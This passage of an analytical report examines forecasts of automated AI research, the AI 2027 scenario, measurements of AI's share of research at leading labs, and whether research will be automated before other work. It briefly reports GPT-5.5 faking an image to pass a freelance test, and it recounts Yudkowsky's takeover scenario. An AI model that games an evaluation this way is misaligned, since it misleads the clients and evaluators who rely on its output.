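By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Most of the gain comes late. Efficiency doubles 3.7 times in the first twelve months, compared with 2.7 times at today's pace, and then more than five times in the next five months. An observer could therefore see nothing dramatic for most of the first year.

The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, and the 76 percent figure depends on Ho and Whitfill's implausibly high λ. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months. With Davidson and Houlden's median exponents and the same starting pace, it takes about ten years. The 1.5-year figure therefore depends on the central estimates from human research still holding after full automation, and on nothing else slowing progress.

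### The time around the loop

Both calculations allow the doublings to keep getting shorter. Ord argues that they leave out the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor that is ready to do research. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately helped to produce the next. But a better training method does little to help the automated researchers until the company has trained a model with it.

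Suppose that each generation takes three months. The first doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After a year, efficiency has risen almost 33,000-fold, and the doubling time has halved with each generation, from three months to about eleven days. But the company has completed only four generations, each with a finite gain. A fixed generation time therefore rules out a vertical asymptote, a date by which capabilities exceed every finite level, however large the gains become.

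To reach such a date, the company would have to go around the loop infinitely many times before it, which is possible only if the time per trip shrinks toward zero quickly enough. Trips of 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75, and so on never total more than six months. If the trips instead take 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3 and 3/4, they still shrink toward zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit. Any minimum trip length, even a day, also rules out the asymptote. If the trips do shrink fast enough, adding the same small gain each time would be enough to produce the asymptote.

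Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that progress would speed up until AI systems could shorten generation times no further, then settle at a fast but steady percentage growth rate, and later level off as the software approached its limits. On this view, capabilities would not go to infinity in finite time, but years of progress could still be compressed into months. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

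### Getting around the training run

Feedback loops in AI development vary widely in length. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving the methods used in the main training run takes months, and improving a scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, takes seconds. The fast loops are the least promising on their own. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will probably run out of useful changes quickly, because the model itself stays the same.

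If every generation needs a new three-month main training run, a company can complete at most four generations a year. It could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but each generation would then improve less on the last. After an eightfold gain, for example, it could train for the full three months with eight times the effective compute, train for six weeks with four times the effective compute, or train a model as good as the last one in eleven days.

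Davidson and Houlden include this trade-off in a variant of their simulation. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training time has to halve, which uses up one doubling of software. In a typical accelerating run, the pace then doubles after every six software doublings instead of five. The overall chances barely change, partly because a company whose progress is slowing can let its training runs become longer again. But the variant sets no minimum length for a training run. Six halvings would cut a three-month run to less than a day and a half, and if training runs can't be that short, the variant understates the effect of retraining.

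A company could also keep improving the same model after its main training run, through further training or better tools. This could shorten the loop to weeks or days, but only for some kinds of improvement. A new network design would normally still need a new main run. Chan and colleagues mention both this approach and shorter runs, and say there is no direct evidence on how far either can go.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, found a larger effect from training runs than Davidson and Houlden did. When it added explicit training runs to its model in August 2026, progress after the automation of coding became somewhat slower and very fast scenarios became less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allowed for unforeseen delays. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the automation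 of coding and AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### AI 2027 as a dated forecast

The same group wrote the best-known account of a research phase, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, a model especially good at AI research, and uses it internally. It releases Agent-1 in early 2026, after competitors have caught up with its previous public model. By then, AI assistance has sped up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50 percent. In late 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, a version that costs a tenth as much.

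In January 2027, OpenBrain's internal and public systems begin to diverge. The company keeps Agent-2 for its own research, where it triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The story gets around long training runs by having OpenBrain update Agent-2 every day, so its training never really finishes. Agent-3, which outperforms the best human programmers, is in use inside the company from March. In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version, to the public. The next model, Agent-4, is also internal at first.

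In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the dates. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need with a fixed stock of chips, then divide by a speed-up that grows as the AI systems improve. They estimate that humans alone would need about 19 years to get from an AI system that matches the best human researchers, but is faster and cheaper, to one that is vastly better than them. This would take nine months at 25 times the human pace, and less than one month at 250 times. With the speed-up rising from 25 to 250 during this step, their median forecast is four months.

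| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast (80 percent range) | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the best human coders, but faster and cheaper | March 2027 | Assumed to be March 2027 | 5 |
| Matches the best human AI researchers, but faster and cheaper | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Vastly better than the best AI researchers | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
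| Vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

The whole sequence takes nine months in the story and about thirteen in the median forecast, but the range for the last milestone is three months to more than seventy years. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The median forecast is also faster than most of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which give about a 20 percent chance of an even faster explosion, by a rough calculation.

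By December 2026, only the story's opening chapters could be compared with real events, so the research phase itself was still untested. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. The chapter for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up well. The mid-2026 chapter's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind also seemed about right. But the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the story, and a survey measure of how much AI was on the public's mind had not risen as predicted.

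A real model, Claude Mythos Preview, also had a short wait between internal use and release. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February 2026 and gave selected outside organisations access on 7 April, six weeks later. Like Agent-1, it stayed inside the company for weeks or months, far less time than it would take to automate research from start to finish.

The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. In April 2025, their single most likely year was 2027, but their median dates were later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it assumed smaller gains from partial automation. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median became earlier, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. That median is for the point at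 which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The August 2026 update brought the dates slightly closer still. In its simplest method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coding at the leading companies twice as fast, and he takes full automation to mean a speed-up of 20. He expects the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so full automation would arrive in the spring of 2028. Two other methods gave similar dates. All three assume that companies move as fast as is technically possible. The dates are also for automating coding, which may happen some time before AI systems can run a whole research programme.

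### The jump at release

How much the public would notice depends on how fast AI improves and how long a company goes between releases. Suppose a company releases nothing for six months while its AI systems improve at ten times the old pace. When it releases its newest system, the public gets 6 × 10 = 60 months, or five years, of progress at once. At twice the old pace, the same wait produces a jump of one year.

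| Pace of overall progress | One month without a release | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1 month of progress | 3 months | 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| Ten times as fast | 10 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress is much easier than increasing it tenfold. With a fixed stock of chips, all the progress has to come from software, so doubling the pace requires software to improve four times as fast as before, and a tenfold increase requires it to improve twenty times as fast. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, 75 percent of the initial software speed-ups are above four and only 17 percent are above twenty.

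A large jump between models doesn't require secrecy. If each generation takes three months and progress runs at ten times the old pace, every new model is ahead of the last by what used to be 2.5 years of progress, even if the company releases it the day it is finished. If the company instead releases each model six weeks after it starts using it, the public sees progress at the same speed, only six weeks later. But those six weeks amount to more than a year of progress at the old pace, and the company's own systems are always that far ahead of the public's.

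How much progress a company hides by delaying releases also depends on when it delays them. On Chan and colleagues' path, a company that released nothing for the first six months after full automation would hide slightly more software progress than the old pace would produce in six months. If it instead released nothing for the six months before progress reached ten times the old pace, it would hide more than two years' worth at the old pace.

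## How much of AI research do AI systems already do?

No AI company had fully automated its research by early December 2026. AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading companies, and at Anthropic they led about a quarter of the research work under human supervision. Google DeepMind, however, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, which is compatible with the other findings because they measure different things. The share of code written by AI is the easiest of these measures to count, but it is the weakest indicator of how fast AI is improving.

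### Share of code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code, the company's coding tool, launched in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

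At Google DeepMind, AI made 91.3 percent of code changes by September, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu. This figure counts changes rather than lines of code, so it doesn't show that Google DeepMind is further ahead.

Neither figure measures how much of the thinking the AI did. Code that an AI typed counts as AI-written whether the engineer specified a function in detail and checked every line or delegated a week's work in a one-sentence prompt.

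In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed.

### Share of whole tasks

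Measuring AI's share of AI research requires a list of the tasks that research involves. The US government's O\*NET database lists tasks for about 1,000 occupations, but those for computer research scientists are too vague to be much use here. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho divide AI research into more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. They rate each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from start to finish with little or no human involvement), and acknowledge that the ratings are quite subjective.

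Anthropic applied this scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. ifeng's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The results for August were:

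| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | People do most of it, with some help from AI at most | Less than 10 percent |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close human direction | More than 64 percent |
| 4 | AI does most of it from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | About 26 percent |
| 5 | AI does all of it with little or no human involvement | None |

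The share at level 4 had been about 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues describe level 4 as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level supervision. This slightly overstates the AI's independence, because the definition allows for cases where a person has to correct the AI along the way.

The rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months exaggerates the improvement in Claude's ability because of the cut-off between levels. If Claude was already doing large parts of many tasks in March, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of them from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time. The share could soon jump again for the same reason, since nearly two thirds of the work is now at level 3. Claude models also rate how much Claude contributes, and they may miss the same problems as the model they are judging.

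OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge that it had met the goal. OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated researcher that can choose its own research questions.

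OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day to write research code, monitor training runs and help with technical problems. Fewer researchers now ask colleagues for help with failing experiments, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

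But running time measures input, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

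According to Huxiu, Google DeepMind reports that 11.9 percent of its requests to merge code were "fully autonomous", meaning that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote core parts themselves. This cut-off is crude, because a change that needed three short prompts counts the same as one that an engineer mostly rewrote.

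### Quality of research judgement

Of the tasks on Epoch AI's list, people seem to have kept the most control over deciding what to work on, which projects to continue and where to put resources. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that agents produce. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because planning would be a small share even if agents did all of it. A decision may take one sentence, while the code that carries it out may take thousands of lines. Anthropic's tests provide more direct evidence.

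Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so a real training run would speed up by far less.

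In another project, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The problem may have suited agents because it had a clear score, which much research lacks.

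Anthropic has also tried to compare Claude's judgement with that of its researchers. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whose idea was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

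These moments favour the AI, because Anthropic chose them knowing that the researcher had made a poor move. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. If every research decision resembled one group or the other, researchers would have to make poor moves in about two thirds of their decisions for Mythos Preview to have the better idea at least half the time. That seems unlikely for skilled staff. A model like this could be very useful for suggesting alternatives when a project is stuck but still be a poor replacement for the person running it.

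According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems are also better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. That could weaken the compute objection, since a company that chooses its experiments better gets more out of the same chips. But choosing experiments for a given task is only part of research judgement. Someone still has to decide which tasks are worth doing, and a bad choice of task can waste months of well-chosen experiments.

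### Speed of progress

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve the next systems, and connects it with faster releases.

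The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu used the term in its broad sense, which covers any help from AI. In an Associated Press story that ABC News republished as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of recursive self-improvement in this sense had been going on for years. A company can also release models more often without capabilities rising faster, if each release is a smaller improvement.

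AI could have been a major factor in Google DeepMind's progress even though the pace stayed the same. Ideas get harder to find, so a company needs more and more research just to keep its pace. AI may have supplied some of the extra research, and the company might have slowed down without it. The October finding still deserves more weight on whether progress has sped up, because it addresses that question directly, whereas Kavukcuoglu was talking about what lay behind the company's growing capabilities.

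Outsiders rarely get to check such statements. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described one report on the companies' work in October as "a rare look". METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

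One public disagreement is about whether Anthropic's models have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, a point at which the company would treat the risk as more serious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

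### Why people overestimate their own gains

The largest estimates of AI's effect on speed come from the people who use it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 staff in depth, and concluded that engineers were getting a lot more done. In the March 2026 poll behind the fourfold figure, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. None of them worked without AI for the poll, so they had to imagine the comparison.

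METR directly measured how AI affects programmers' working time in a trial it published in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, but it increased their time by 19 percent. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

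The slowdown itself is out of date, because the programmers used AI tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. They were also working on code they already knew very well. But their error in judging their own speed is still relevant. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect exactly the same error with different tools and people, but Anthropic also believes the true gain was somewhat below fourfold.

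People may overestimate how much time AI saves them because work feels quicker when it takes less effort, or because they forget the time they spent writing prompts and checking results. Some also count work they would never have done by hand. For example, in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the estimate overstates how much work Claude saved.

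Suppose an engineer used to finish the ten most valuable tasks on a list each week, and now finishes forty. If each of the extra thirty is worth a tenth as much as one of the original ten, output has risen fourfold but its value has risen by only 30 percent. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking its staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, but it suspects that many did not think the question through.

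Even careful surveys, including the one METR ran among technical workers in 2026, have no comparison group that works without AI. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company had used in a February 2026 risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. A randomised trial is better at measuring how quickly one person finishes a task, but it can't measure how quickly a whole company's research advances.

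### Most of the code, little of the delay

Writing code is only one stage of a research project. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project at Larch takes ten weeks, and AI then takes over all the coding and does it ten times as fast.

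| Stage | Before AI | After AI takes over coding |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 4 weeks | 0.4 weeks |
| Waiting for experiments | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Reviewing code | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Total | 10 weeks | 7.4 weeks |

AI now writes all of the code, but the project is only about 1.35 times as fast. Review takes longer because there is more code to read. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes the same problem in the wider software industry. Anthropic's staff also now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

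If growing compute accounts for half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, making software research 1.35 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only about 18 percent. A company might not notice a speedup of that size in a capability index over a few months, especially if new ideas were also getting harder to find.

Larch could use the time it saves to run more projects. Each project used to need seven weeks of human work and now needs four, so the same staff could handle 1.75 times as many. But those projects would need 1.75 times as many experiments, and if Larch's chips are already busy, the extra ones would have to wait. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had grown significantly too. More coding by AI may therefore explain only part of the rise. OpenAI expects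 overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.

But a small gain today is a poor guide to the gain once AI takes over the remaining stages. If AI also cut Larch's choosing and reviewing to a day (0.2 weeks) each, the project would take 3.8 weeks, most of it spent waiting for experiments. If AI then chose better experiments that needed only half as much compute, and the waiting shrank in proportion, the project would take 2.3 weeks, less than a quarter of the time it took before AI. These further changes would save 5.1 weeks, compared with the 2.6 weeks Larch saved by automating the coding.

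## Will AI research be automated before most other work?

AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but they are also getting better at other work. Whether they take over AI research well before most other jobs depends on how hard each kind of work is for them and where people choose to use them.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI essay, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the fullest case that most other work will be automated before AI research. They argue that ordinary work is worth much more than research, and that any system able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs.

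### How much research is worth

Erdil and Barnett begin with the sources of growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which rose by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of this came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more or better equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment cannot explain. In official figures, privately funded research accounts for only 0.2 of those 0.8 points, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that publicly funded research added about as much again. Private and public research together therefore account for about 0.4 points, or about 20 percent of labour productivity growth. Much of the rest of total factor productivity growth came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

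Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of output with respect to labour at about 0.6, roughly five times the figure for research. On their estimates, 10 percent more labour would raise output by about 6 percent, and 10 percent more research by a little over 1 percent. Firms also have less incentive to use AI for research because other firms learn from the results and capture part of the benefit.

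These figures may understate the contribution of research. Some economists attribute all growth in total factor productivity to research, but even their estimates imply an elasticity of only about 0.3, half that of labour. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they expect broad automation to add more.

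But the most valuable work to automate is not always the first that machines can do. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, although driving trucks is worth far more to the economy than playing chess. The growth figures also average over every kind of research, from drug trials to car design. A frontier AI company can use its own results unusually directly, because a better model is its product. So the figures are good evidence about where AI will eventually earn most of its money, but weak evidence about which work it will automate first.

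### The skills in a researcher's job

The essay's other argument bears more directly on whether AI research will be automated before other work. Erdil and Barnett judged that six of the 14 tasks the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists need only abstract reasoning, meaning work with language, logic or mathematics. The six include writing articles, applying for grants and setting standard drug doses, but only one of them is among the five most important tasks. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether each needs only abstract reasoning, complex use of a computer, or a person physically present. Much of the work needed more than abstract reasoning.

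One argument is that automating research requires AI systems that can use ordinary software, coordinate with people, complete long projects and handle physical equipment. Systems with these skills could already do a great many routine jobs.

However, medical scientists are a poor proxy for AI researchers. The table lists the eight tasks that Erdil and Barnett thought required more than abstract reasoning, each with its nearest equivalent in AI research.

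| Medical scientist | AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Handling toxic materials safely | None |
| Preparing and analysing tissue samples | Preparing and checking training data |
| Operating microscopes and other instruments | Running experiments on a cluster of chips |
| Evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms | Testing a trained model |
| Planning and directing studies | Planning and directing a research programme |
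| Developing methods and instruments | Developing training methods and tests |
| Studying health and bodily processes | Studying how models behave |
| Investigating the causes of disease | Working out why a training run failed |

An AI researcher can do everything in the right-hand column at a keyboard. AI research could therefore be automated before most other work simply because so many other jobs, such as nursing and construction, require physical labour. It is much less clear whether AI research would be automated before other computer work. Planning a research programme still takes judgement and months of coherent effort, and a system that could do that might well be able to run an insurer's claims department.

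AI researchers do most of their work in code and text commands, which suit language models, while office workers spend much of their time clicking through visual interfaces designed for people. A system could therefore be very good at AI research and still be clumsy at office work.

### Why research might come first

Chan and colleagues think AI research "may well be automated before most other work". It is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. An agent that changes some training code can find out within hours whether the model trains faster, and the AI company can use the result to train the next agent. Advances in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. AI companies also know their own workflows better than anyone else's and have unmatched data on them, such as years of code changes and failed experiments. A company that automates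 its research also gains a large advantage over its competitors.

High pay and tolerance for mistakes are also reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work. Suppose the first capable agents cost $100 for each hour of human work they replace. They would cost less than a leading AI researcher but more than a claims clerk, so employers would use them for research first. Research also depends more on its best ideas than on its average ones. If one idea in twenty works and a quick test can identify it, the other nineteen do little harm. An insurer could not tolerate that error rate in its letters to customers. AI research also has few of the licensing rules that govern medicine or law.

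Strategic value could also matter more than economic value. Even if automating office work would add more to national output, a government competing with a rival might put scarce chips into AI research, chip design, cyber operations and weapons. This would affect what people use AI systems for once the systems are capable enough, but it would not make research easier to automate. Strategic value also matters less while private companies decide how to use most of the chips, since they need revenue from customers to pay for the chips.

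Clear measures of success exist mostly at the lower levels of the research process. An agent can quickly measure the speed of a training run, but nobody can test as quickly whether a company chose the right research programme for the year. Chan and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for engineering and well-specified experiments, and weaker for the decisions that people still make.

AI companies have both commercial and research incentives to automate software engineering. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs paying around $70,000. By total pay, software is about nine times as large a market as writing. A company that cared only about sales would still have a strong reason to automate programming early, and its own researchers would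 benefit immediately.

### The argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Well before AI could write useful code, people were arguing about whether AI research would be automated ahead of most other work. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI would transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Specifically, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, more than five times the usual rate.

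Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one. Since developers try to make their systems useful, the slightly worse system should be almost as valuable. If a company could raise a large sum to build a system that could take over the world, it would have been worth spending half that sum six months earlier on a system that could only transform the world. Extremely powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already greatly changed.

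In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky rejected the inference that slightly worse technology would have slightly smaller effects. His main example was vaccines, which scientists could already design in a day but could not sell until regulators had approved them, so faster design would hardly change the sale date. He thought rules and institutions also limited output in housing, aircraft and translation more than a lack of cleverness did. He suggested that the company that built world-ending AI might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but that approval would come a few years too late. He expected world output to stay near its trend until an AI system was powerful enough to get around human institutions, at which point he expected it to kill everyone.

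None of those obstacles would stop a company from using a new system on its own research. Yudkowsky sketched a case where a lab tries an AI on a dozen internal experiments, then has the next version improve itself and gets a much better one. He also thought feedback loops have sharp thresholds. For example, the reaction in a nuclear pile dies down if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average but keeps growing if each produces 1.001, even though the two designs are almost identical.

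Christiano answered that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build better factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors. He also expected AI to automate AI research gradually. Coding assistants would be poor at first, then slightly better, and eventually AI would double the speed of the whole field. The next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three. By then he expected enormous investment and probably trillions of dollars in revenue. He therefore thought that ordinary work and AI research would change together, and visibly.

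Yudkowsky did not predict this long stretch of partial automation. When Christiano raised the idea of AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky replied that it sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. His argument supports the view that AI research will be automated before most other work, but he expected this to happen abruptly.

Christiano said he would have had little confidence in his forecast if AI had brought radical change as early as 2025, because some of its assumptions would have failed. If powerful AI arrives quickly, weaker systems have less time to spread.

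### Paid remote work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best current test of AI on ordinary remote work. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, 3D design, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, 358 freelancers supplied the 240 projects, which were worth $144,000 in total. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200.

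An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must finish the project alone. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5 percent. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement may come from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work. But the results leave out newer models such as GPT-6, so the best rate by December was probably higher.

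Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had reached that limit, each success would have cost about $950, several times the price of the median project. The actual cost was lower because most attempts stayed under the limit, but a client would still have had to pay for the failures and for someone to identify the successes.

Checking such work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, almost three times the score human evaluators gave. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which the judge could have noticed only by opening the 3D model.

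AI systems usually fail more often on coding tasks that take people longer, but their success rate on the freelance projects did not fall with project length. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Progress on long coding tasks is therefore weak evidence about when AI will be able to do a short job of another kind.

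AI can also reduce paid work without completing whole projects alone, because a client may use a chatbot instead of hiring anyone. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the freelance platform Upwork acknowledged early in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. The number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of the year. But the number of projects of all kinds fell by 19.1 percent, and a general decline can have causes other than AI. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), two UCLA researchers who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026 found a much smaller effect, with demand falling by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to AI.

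### Office tasks

AI systems already match people on some tests of office work. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations, yet Epoch AI described the effect on the economy as muted. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score on either would not show that AI can do a whole job, which includes working out what needs doing and dealing with other people's half-finished work.

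To get closer to a real job, the February article tested AI agents on three tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Code rebuilt the interactive web page for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, but after about forty comments the draft still had so many small faults that starting again seemed better. ChatGPT's browser agent had to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack, part of a job that takes a person about two hours. It copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

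This is one person's experience with models that were well behind the best by December, but it matches a broader measurement. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system completes 50% of the time. For tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking, the time horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figure, which comes mostly from software tasks. With a 100-fold gap, a model that could handle five hours of software work could handle only three minutes of visual computer work.

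AI time horizons on software and visual computer work were both doubling about twice a year. The gap of 40 to 100 times between them is five to seven doublings, so visual computer work was roughly three years behind software. This favours the view that AI research will be automated before most other work, because it relies mostly on the skills that are ahead. The lag could shrink quickly if companies put more effort into computer use, and they have a strong commercial reason to do so.

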